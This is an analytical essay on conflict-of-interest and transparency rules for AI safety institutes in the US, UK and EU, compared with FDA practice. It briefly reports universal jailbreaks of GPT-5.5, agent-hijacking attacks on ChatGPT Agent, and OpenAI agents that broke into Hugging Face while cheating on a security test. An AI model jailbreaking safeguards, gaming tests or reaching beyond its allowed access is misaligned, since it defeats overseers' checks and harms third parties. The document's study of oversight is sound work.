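NIST's best argument is that members do research. A CRADA is defined as an agreement to carry out specified research or development, and members bring data and models as well as opinions. Much of the output is for industry. When NIST was recruiting in 2023, it quoted its adviser Jacob Taylor as saying that the agency was "responsible for helping industry understand how to manage the risks" of AI products. He was describing advice from the government to companies, which the Act does not cover. Such advice also resembles the guideline for doctors in *Sofamor Danek*.

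But Congress had stated whom that guideline was for. No statute does this for the AI consortium, so NIST would have to rely on its own account of the consortium's purpose. The CRADA statute does not help much, because it authorises joint research without exempting that research from the Advisory Committee Act.

NIST has also described the consortium's work inconsistently. In 2024 it said the consortium would develop guidelines and standards for AI "measurement and policy", but its 2026 announcement of the same work mentions only measurement. Whatever the reason for the change, it helps NIST, because the court in the Climate Working Group case relied partly on the fact that the group had given policy advice.

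The 2023 plan also assigned a working group to write guidance for federal agencies, which is the plaintiff's best evidence from that period. Companies that help draft guidance on how federal agencies should manage AI risks come very close to giving those agencies recommendations. NIST could reply that the guidance was its own and that members supplied only technical material. That reply would be stronger if NIST's staff had written the text and members had commented separately. If a working group of companies agreed on a draft and NIST issued it, the members would at least have been advising NIST.

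The six task groups of 2026 raise the same question to different degrees. The first two columns of the table summarise NIST's announcement.

| Task group | What it is to produce | Research or advice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and evaluation "zero drafts" | Early drafts of standards, which go to private standards bodies | Mostly work for industry |
| Annotation for risks and validity | A tool kit for NIST's own programme on the risks and impacts of AI | Research, though the government is the main user |
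| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranking of the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | Close to advice, if NIST uses the ranking to choose its own research |
| Limitations of generative AI | Ways to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis, with the intelligence agencies' research arm | Research for the government |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing data, models and tests | Mostly work for industry |
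| Chemical and biological security | Shared insights on new methods of measurement | Unclear, because it depends on what officials do with the insights |

Research for the government is not always advice. For example, a contractor who builds the government a better thermometer has not recommended anything. The group on evaluation methods is more likely to count as giving advice, because deciding which problems matter most is a judgement and NIST is an obvious recipient of it. GSA's rules exempt individual advice, and NIST might argue that it collects input from each member separately, but a list of priorities that the members agree on is a collective product.

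The steering committees may be the weakest point in NIST's position because their members, like those of an advisory committee, help a federal manager plan research but leave the decision to the manager. NIST could argue that any joint project needs planning, and that discussing next month's experiments is part of the research. That argument is persuasive for schedules and laboratory methods, but less so if a committee of developers recommends which dangers the government should study first.

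A court would probably accept that most of the consortium does research. But the Act also covers subgroups, so a plaintiff could ask for the papers of one task group or steering committee without having to show that the whole consortium of 280 organisations is an advisory committee.

NIST doesn't appear to have published its reasons for treating the consortium as exempt, and no court seems to have ruled on the matter. Federal News Network's *Special consortium offers AI-safety advice to government* called it an "advisory group", but that label has no legal weight. A lawsuit would most likely come from someone who asked NIST for documents or admission to a meeting and was refused. As in other cases under the Act, the most likely result is that NIST would have to hand over documents.

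### What the Act would change

Unlike the consortium, the National AI Advisory Committee, which NIST also supports, is a formal committee. Congress required its creation in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and it advises the President and the government's AI office. The Commerce Department named its first members in 2022, including people from Google and Microsoft. It has a charter and comes under the Advisory Committee Act, so its meetings are normally public.

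According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Seeks Brainiacs for AI and Quake Safety Committees, No Lobbyists*, a summary of a 2025 notice on NIST's advisory committees, many outside members are special government employees, and some must file a confidential financial disclosure every year. Section 208 therefore applies to these special government employees, but not to a Google engineer who helps write a test method in the consortium.

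The consortium is therefore more attractive than the committee to a company that hopes to shape technical details in private.

If the Act did apply to the consortium, NIST would easily meet some of its requirements. A federal employee already controls the work, and more than 280 organisations of different kinds could be a reasonably balanced group, certainly more balanced than eight drug companies. But NIST currently selects qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, which doesn't ensure balance within a task group. Openness would be the larger change, because NIST currently gives its full list of activities only to members, and it could hardly continue to do so if the meetings and papers were public.

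NIST already has the control over its consortium that the Act would require, but it has few of the duties to the public that the Act attaches to that control.

Congress could settle the question. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2024, would have written the AI Safety Institute and a consortium to support it into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that July, but it had not passed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

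A statute creating the consortium would not by itself exempt it from the Advisory Committee Act, since the Act also covers committees that Congress establishes. Congress would have to exempt the consortium or state clearly that its purpose is research. It could also write an intermediate rule, as it did for the National Academy of Sciences in 1997.

### The testing agreements

CAISI examines unreleased models under agreements with individual companies. The Advisory Committee Act almost certainly doesn't apply to these agreements, because a single company that lets the government test its model is not a committee.

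In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements, a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. According to Waters, in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and, with its British counterpart, would suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. If so, either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking a contract.

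On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agency had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan. MeriTalk reports that those partnerships were with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the new agreements, developers may give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

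The public knows who signed, when, and roughly what kind of testing they agreed to. NIST does not seem to have published the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how long before release a company must hand over a model, whether it may see or delay a report, or what happens if it withdraws. It is also unclear whether the 2026 agreements are CRADAs, which would determine whether the strong confidentiality provisions apply.

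The results are only partly public. In September 2025, after joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on security flaws, NIST (2025) referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details of the improvements the companies had made. A company's account of its own test can be accurate and still leave out what it did not fix. CAISI has also published its own assessments of some models, and its page still links to one of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

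Since then, CAISI has disclosed less. In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. NIST has since announced guidance from the renamed centre on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, so it has not stopped publishing altogether. But general guidance does not show how a particular company's model performed.

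The White House has also been secretive about its own testing plans. It said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

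There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A report on how a model with its safeguards removed helps plan a biological attack could also help an attacker, and developers need to protect trade secrets. These reasons do not justify withholding the ordinary terms of an agreement, such as who may delay a report. The FDA and C-Path published their memoranda of understanding without revealing anything about a drug.

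CAISI also depends on the companies in a way the FDA does not. A drug company must give the FDA its data or it cannot sell the drug. An AI developer that dislikes CAISI's findings can send its next model late, or perhaps not at all. A cautious CAISI manager who owns no shares in the developer and accepts no meals from it may therefore still soften a report to keep access to its models, and the conflict-of-interest laws do not cover that motive.

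They also do not cover pressure from inside the government. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

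CAISI is badly placed to resist such pressure. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and the acting director also runs NIST. If the President's staff asked for a milder report on a favoured company's model, section 208 would forbid it only when the official involved had a financial stake. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice the change, because the agreements and many of the results are unpublished.

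## What binds AI safety institutes in Britain and the European Union?

The British and European bodies that test advanced AI both work closely with the companies that build it, but only the European one can punish them. The British institute works mostly under general civil service rules. The European Union also has general staff rules, and it has added some specifically for AI.

### A research organisation inside a ministry

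The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before and after release. Like CAISI, it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release.

No Act of Parliament created AISI, and it has no legal identity separate from the government. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI priority access to the company's models, but the parties are Google and the Secretary of State, acting for the Crown.

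AISI's employees are generally civil servants. *Director AISI*, DSIT's advertisement for the institute's top job, offered a Civil Service pension. The Civil Service Code requires officials to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and forbids them to accept gifts or hospitality that might reasonably be seen to compromise their judgement. The more detailed Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare shares whose value they could raise through their jobs, and to stay out of decisions that could affect the value of their investments.

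These rules have much the same purpose as section 208 of the US criminal code, but a British official who breaks them would normally face discipline from her employer rather than prosecution. Neither code requires her to sell shares in an AI company, whereas the FDA makes most of its staff sell their drug shares.

An AISI researcher who kept shares in a developer would have to stay out of tests of that developer's models, as at CAISI. AISI recruits from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director, between them, have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

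AISI does not appear to have published its own policy on shares held by its researchers or on staff on loan from companies. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research, has published a policy requiring people on loan from other institutions to declare their interests every year.

### The chair's investments

The government has disclosed much more about AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. When he took the post in June 2023, he had investments in the AI companies Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he agreed to hold no investments directly related to the institute's work. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 value, so he did not benefit from any later rise. He also arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability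 AI.

Hogarth must withdraw from purchasing decisions about companies in which he has a financial interest, and he may not share inside information with his outside businesses. He is still a partner at the investment firm Plural but takes no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope.

These terms are stricter than the general code for civil servants. Fixing the price was especially sensible because Anthropic has grown enormously since 2023, and a chair who still owned part of it would have had a strong reason to want it to succeed. But Hogarth agreed the terms individually with DSIT's most senior official, so they do not bind the next chair or any staff. The register, last updated in February 2025, lists his term as ending in December 2025, but AISI's website still listed him as chair in June 2026.

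### Leavers, records and advisory groups

British civil servants who leave for a company come under the Business Appointment Rules. For up to two years they may need permission to take an outside job, and the government can make them wait or forbid them to lobby it. It can also restrict behind-the-scenes advice, which US law mostly permits. However, the rules are not statutory, and the government can do little to punish someone who has already left. It is unclear how strictly AISI applies them to researchers, whose most likely next employers include the companies whose models they have tested.

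The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, promised "publicly accountable evaluations". Because AISI is part of DSIT, anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. But the Act has exemptions, including for national security, commercial interests and information received in confidence, so DSIT could probably withhold most of what a developer told AISI about an unreleased model.

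Requests about advisers' interests have had some success. In 2024 someone asked for the declarations of interests of Matt Clifford, a government adviser on AI. ARIA, a public research agency that he chairs, also lists him as vice chair of AISI's external advisory board in its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026). DSIT said in its *Response* (2024) that it had published Clifford's declaration that day. It also released appointment documents, but it treated the value of an individual's shareholdings as exempt personal data. An outsider could therefore learn that an adviser had a stake in a company, but not what it was worth.

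Britain seems to have no statute like the US Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to be open and balanced. The Government Office for Science's code of practice encourages scientific advisory committees to publish their minutes and members' interests, but the code is guidance, and it is unclear whether the government applies it to AISI's advisers. If AISI asked eight developers to meet monthly and recommend safety tests, the public could request the papers but would have no general right to attend.

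### Agreements with developers

The British government has published its memoranda with several AI companies, whereas NIST does not seem to have published CAISI's testing agreements. The Google DeepMind memorandum, which runs for 36 months, is voluntary and not legally binding. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* contain the same disclaimer.

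The DeepMind text omits most of what an outsider would want to know about testing, including how long before release AISI will receive a model and whether the company may see or delay a report.

The memorandum between Google and DSIT also covers much more than safety. They will explore a "Gemini for Government" service, and Google will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum. DSIT is therefore responsible for testing Google's models while it considers bringing them into public services. Under the memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for government contracts. This protects Google's competitors, but an official who has promoted Gemini would find a bad report embarrassing and could still interfere with AISI's findings.

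The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data, joint publications and research on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. An AISI scientist could help DeepMind develop a monitoring method and later test a model that depends on it. AISI does not appear to have published a rule on whether the same person may do both.

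### Company money in the Alignment Project

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The fund started with more than £15 million and had passed £27 million by February 2026. Its backers include companies whose models AISI tests.

The table combines figures from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* and its later *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The entry for Anthropic comes from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

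| Company | Announced contribution |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | Computing resources, with no value given |
| Microsoft | Support, with no amount given |

The other backers are public bodies, charities and investors, including the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the total. Its money pays for outside researchers, not AISI's own staff, so AISI could continue testing OpenAI's models if the company withdrew. But AISI would lose a large part of what the government calls its flagship project, which gives its managers some reason to keep OpenAI happy.

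The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains who chose the grants. The project team assigned research sponsors to applicants. These sponsors reviewed short proposals, then helped shortlisted applicants improve them. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might favour applications they had helped to write. The FDA's drug centre requires a less strict separation between its liaisons and its reviewers.

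According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

The companies' role in these choices is less clear. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money did not influence the selection and only let the fund support more projects that had already passed review. That is plausible, since OpenAI's support became public months after applications closed. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, and it is not publicly known whether either used this right.

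AISI also told applicants that publication restrictions would depend partly on who funded their work. A developer with a say in both selection and publication could avoid research likely to embarrass it, although there is no evidence that any developer did so.

Some of the project's expert advisers have ties to funders or applicants. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. The advisers guide the project's direction but did not necessarily choose the winners. AISI's announcement does not name the reviewers or mention whether anyone withdrew, so outsiders cannot check whether advisers with ties took part in the selection.

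In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected to open a second round in the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026.

### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, is the closest match to the FDA because companies cannot simply refuse to deal with it. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce those duties, which it does through the AI Office.

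The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, using its own staff or outside experts. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main difference from drug regulation is that a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

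Article 68 of the Act creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and alert it to dangerous models. Its members must be independent of every AI provider and may not take instructions from anyone in this work. Each member must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must meet the same standard of independence. The Commission's implementing regulation, adopted in March 2025, allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

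On paper, this is stricter than the FDA's system, in which an outside adviser with shares in a competing company can get a waiver. But much depends on how independence is defined. A professor employed by a provider is clearly not independent, but it is harder to judge one whose students use a provider's free computing credits. If the AI Office excluded everyone with such ties, it might struggle to find enough people who understand the newest models.

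Article 68 does not require the panel to meet in public. The Act also creates an advisory forum of companies, researchers and civil society groups. The forum must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and publish a yearly report. This balance requirement is the nearest European equivalent to the one US law imposes on advisory committees.

### EU rules for staff and leavers

AI Office officials are subject to the EU Staff Regulations. They may not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest, including a family or financial one, that could impair their independence. They also may not keep a stake in a company under the Commission's authority if the stake is large enough that it could impair their independence. This rule is less strict than the FDA's restrictions on drug shares but stricter than the British code, which generally lets officials keep their shares if they declare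 them and stay out of related decisions.

For two years after leaving the Commission, an official must tell it about any new job. If the job relates to her last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission may forbid it or set conditions. For a year after leaving, senior officials normally may not lobby former colleagues on matters they handled.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission applied these rules to a manager who had spent more than 20 years in its competition department. In July 2024 the manager joined an international company to handle competition and regulatory matters. The Ombudsman approved of the Commission's handling of the risk from the manager's old cases and found no maladministration. By that standard, an AI Office evaluator could probably join a developer if she kept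 away from cases she had worked on, even though she would know how the office makes decisions.

### Who wrote the code of practice?

The AI Act states providers' duties in general terms, so the Commission arranged for a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with those duties. In this respect, the code resembles a safety test that the FDA has qualified.

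In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on drafts. The Act gave model providers a special position, because the AI Office could invite all of them to take part in the drafting, while other groups could support the process. The Commission's plan also gave providers their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups.

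In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, published a report that used interviews and lobbying papers to argue that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the EU AI Code of Practice (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) added that a few leading US companies had received privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

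The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that EU officials also rejected the claim that industry pressure had weakened the code. The denial about access is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops. But better access does not prove that the code got worse, because providers know things about their models that outsiders do not, and some of their objections may have been right.

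Providers also had influence that did not depend on meetings, because the code was voluntary and would have achieved little if they had refused to sign it. No consumer group could make a comparable threat. The Commission endorsed the code in August 2025, and EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* lists some of the companies that accepted it.

The two campaign groups also complained to the Ombudsman about contractors that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that Wavestone, a French consultancy, had agreed to help companies deploy Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another contractor, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from AI services. The Commission's tender had ruled out contractors whose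 conflicting interests might harm their work. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not responded to them before they complained. It is unclear how the complaint ended.

Earlier cases suggest that their argument was reasonable. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case* reports that the Ombudsman criticised the Commission for hiring BlackRock, a large investment company, to study bank supervision without checking carefully enough for conflicts of interest. The European Ombudsman (2023) also recorded that the Commission had ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might see the result as biased.

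### The industrial AI envoy

In May 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. His unpaid role, advising the Commission's president and one of its vice-presidents, runs until the end of March 2027. He is not on the AI Office's staff. Siemens has a large AI business and lobbied to narrow the AI Act. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) lists two more of his board seats, at a company that supplies on-site power for data centres and at an investment fund with digital holdings.

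The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) quotes the Commission's rule that an adviser's duties must not conflict with his outside activities. Bertuzzi's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reports that 41 members of the European Parliament also raised concerns.

The Commission replied that it had safeguards. Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). But Bluewin's *New AI advisor to the EU* reported that a spokesman had declined to give more detail about the safeguards, citing data protection. The Commission also refused to give members of the European Parliament and the news outlet Politico some documents about the appointment, according to UA.News' *EU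 Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*. The Commission argued that Snabe's report would be public and open to scrutiny.

That is a poor substitute for disclosing the safeguards, because readers of the report cannot tell what he left out. The British government disclosed which investments Hogarth had to give up and on what terms. In September the Ombudsman asked the Commission to answer the campaigners' letter. By November she was investigating whether the Commission had properly identified and managed the conflicts. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) sets out the case.

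### The two bodies compared

The last column lists questions that no published rule clearly seems to answer.

| | UK AI Security Institute | European AI Office | Apparent gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness of group advice | The public can request papers, with exemptions. Guidance encourages scientific committees to publish minutes. | Scientific panel members publish their interests. The advisory forum must be balanced and report yearly. | Britain: whether a group of developers advising AISI must be balanced or open. EU: whether the panel must ever meet in public. |
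| Staff interests | Civil servants declare relevant shares and avoid related decisions. The chair has stricter individual terms. | Officials avoid matters in which they have a personal interest, and may not keep stakes that could impair their independence. | Britain: which AI shares researchers must sell, and what applies to staff on loan from companies. Both: when someone who worked with a developer on a method may test its models. |
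| Company money | Developers help fund the Alignment Project, and funders may score applications. | The EU budget pays for the office. Contractors must not have conflicting interests that could harm their work. | Britain: how much a developer may give while AISI tests its models. EU: how large a contractor's commercial stake may be. |
| Later employment | Leavers may need permission for up to two years, under rules without statutory force. | Leavers report new jobs for two years, and the Commission may forbid them or set conditions. | Both: whether a model tester must wait before joining a company whose model she tested. |

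## Which of the FDA's limits would suit AI safety institutes, and which would not?

Most of the limits that the FDA's drug centre places on its liaisons would suit AI safety institutes after some changes. The changes are needed because most institutes have much less power than the FDA and depend much more on companies' goodwill. The one limit that would not suit them is the rule that a liaison may not advise on a particular company's drug, because an institute's main job is to test particular companies' models.

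### How the institutes differ from the FDA

AI safety institutes outside the European Union generally do not approve models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, Britain's AISI tested the model's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets users get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and released the model, although AISI had not been able to test the final version properly. An FDA reviewer in AISI's position could have withheld approval until she had the results.

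An AI tester therefore cannot grant a licence as a favour, so some of the FDA's precautions are unnecessary for now, though this could change. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* recounts. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the findings had little influence on the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing and an agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If a bad result from CAISI could keep a model off the market, its testers would need much the same protection from influence as FDA reviewers.

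Companies pay CAISI no user fees. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, from Congress and a federal technology loan. CAISI does need access from developers, who give it voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of how useful that access can be. CAISI's staff got an early look at ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later found two new security flaws in it. They broke through its protections about half the time by combining these flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent.

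A developer that dislikes an institute's findings could quietly punish it by giving it less access next time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether reduced access was punishment or normal practice.

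The pool of experts is small, and people move between the institutes and AI companies in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, oversaw its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She now heads Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to her Concordia profile. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected the agreements. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, and several of AISI's technical leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

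Transformer reported that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director in April 2026, though an earlier account said that the Commerce Department changed its mind while he was still being hired. According to NDTV, reports at the time suggested that he lost the job because Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration. A published recusal rule would have dealt with his background better. Burns could have stayed out of Anthropic's tests for a fixed period and still supervised those of the four other developers that Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) names as CAISI's partners.

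Employees' shares are a harder problem for AI safety institutes than for the FDA. Transformer noted that some private markets valued Anthropic at as much as $1 trillion in 2026, so an engineer who left with a modest grant of shares may have most of her savings in them. The FDA can tell a reviewer to sell her shares in a listed drug company because she can do so in minutes. A private company can often restrict sales of its shares, so a new CAISI employee might have to ask a developer for a favour to end her financial stake in it. AISI's chair managed to sell his shares at a fixed price, but few junior researchers could negotiate that themselves.

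### Limits that need little change

The FDA's ban on fiduciary roles would suit AI safety institutes almost unchanged. A CAISI scientist on a convener's board would have the same divided loyalty as an FDA toxicologist, and CAISI would lose little by barring her from the board, since she could still attend as an adviser. The ban should also cover firms that evaluate models, because developers may want to buy them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, relays a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a research company that now assesses OpenAI's models. Goodfire reportedly declined. An official on the board of such a firm would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the possible buyer.

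Having the regulator advise without a vote also works well in a consortium that a nonprofit runs. In NIST's consortium, the government makes the decisions, so the companies should be the ones who advise without a vote, while NIST's manager decides and records why.

Institute staff could give more specific advice than an FDA liaison, who is not allowed to say how many studies are enough. An institute that approves nothing could tell developers that 50 trials of an attack are too few and that 500 would probably be enough. The developers might quote this advice as an endorsement, so the institute should put it in writing and keep a copy.

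A nonprofit convener is useful for general research on test methods. It could collect the companies' money and keep the institute out of decisions about spending it. But the institute would lose control of the agenda, and a convener funded by developers' fees may be reluctant to study problems the developers would rather ignore. The institute should therefore join only if universities and public-interest groups have real influence over the programme, and it should decide for itself whether to use the resulting test.

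Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed going further, with an independent, industry-led body to oversee advanced AI. NDTV compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees parts of the US financial sector. Such a body might both write the tests and apply them. C-Path has never had both powers over drugs, because the FDA judges what C-Path's consortia produce.

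A convener would mostly add risk to tests of unreleased models. The developer and the institute can sign an agreement without one. Charnock and colleagues point out that deeper access makes theft more likely, and few developers would want a third organisation to hold their models.

### Tests of a single company's model

The FDA's ban on advice about a particular product cannot apply to an institute's tests, because CAISI's staff could not have helped OpenAI repair ChatGPT Agent by speaking only in general terms about agents. But the ban is meant both to stop one company from getting private help with a regulatory decision and to protect trade secrets, and protecting trade secrets still matters when an institute tests a product.

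The institute needs a rule that lets its staff discuss everything relevant with a developer during a test, but bars them from discussing anyone's unreleased model or unpublished results in a consortium meeting. This rule is hard to follow because a tester who has just defeated one developer's safeguards will remember how she did it when a rival asks about its own safeguards.

The FDA toxicologist in that position has to keep quiet, and the companies may waste money on an experiment as a result, but an AI tester's silence could leave the rival's users exposed to an attack that already works. Testing agreements should therefore let the institute warn other developers about a dangerous technique without naming the model it first worked on. In the United States, getting the developer's consent in advance would be safest, because the law protects companies' confidential information. Developers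 have some reason to agree, since they may benefit from the next warning.

### Keeping advisers and testers apart

Separating advisers from evaluators is right in principle but difficult for a small office. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If CAISI barred staff from testing a developer's models after they had helped that developer with a safeguard, it might have no evaluators left who understood those models.

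Good security testing also mixes the two roles. A tester finds a vulnerability, suggests how the company might fix it, and then checks the fix. She is probably the best person to check it, because she knows how the attack worked. But she is less suited to judging whether the safeguards as a whole are adequate, since some of them now follow her advice.

A workable version would let her check the repair but leave the overall conclusion to a colleague who had not advised the company. If no such colleague is available, the institute could borrow one from another institute. CAISI and AISI already have an agreement to share research and model testing, so each could review conclusions for the other. The developer would have to let both institutes see the evidence, and the extra review might take several days. An institute that made an exception could publish the reason.

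### Publication and payment

Publication matters more for an institute than for the FDA. The FDA issues a public decision when it accepts or rejects a safety test, whereas an institute's report may be the only part of its work the public sees. The FDA's drug centre makes the convener responsible for publishing. For CAISI, the government would also have to be bound by that duty. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

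An institute could promise to publish a summary by a fixed date after a model's release, unless a named official gives a written reason for delay. The summary would need to include more than a score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how and in what context, so that readers can tell how far the results apply elsewhere. Some details would help attackers and have to stay secret. Governments could easily follow the example of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which tried in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to mark where its conclusions drew on evidence that readers could not see.

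The ban on paid access would also suit AI safety institutes, but developers rarely need to pay in cash. They can offer free use of their models, computing credits, or money for research that an institute wants, as several companies have done for AISI's Alignment Project. A ban on all such support would be wasteful, because taxpayers would then have to pay developers for the model use that tests require. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations but does accept access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. A sensible limit would let an institute accept what a test uses up, but nothing that it could keep or spend on other work. Under that limit, AISI would need separate managers for its research fund and its tests.

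### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments have been slow to settle these terms, and private evaluators have been negotiating their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site in total and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material.

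In September, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

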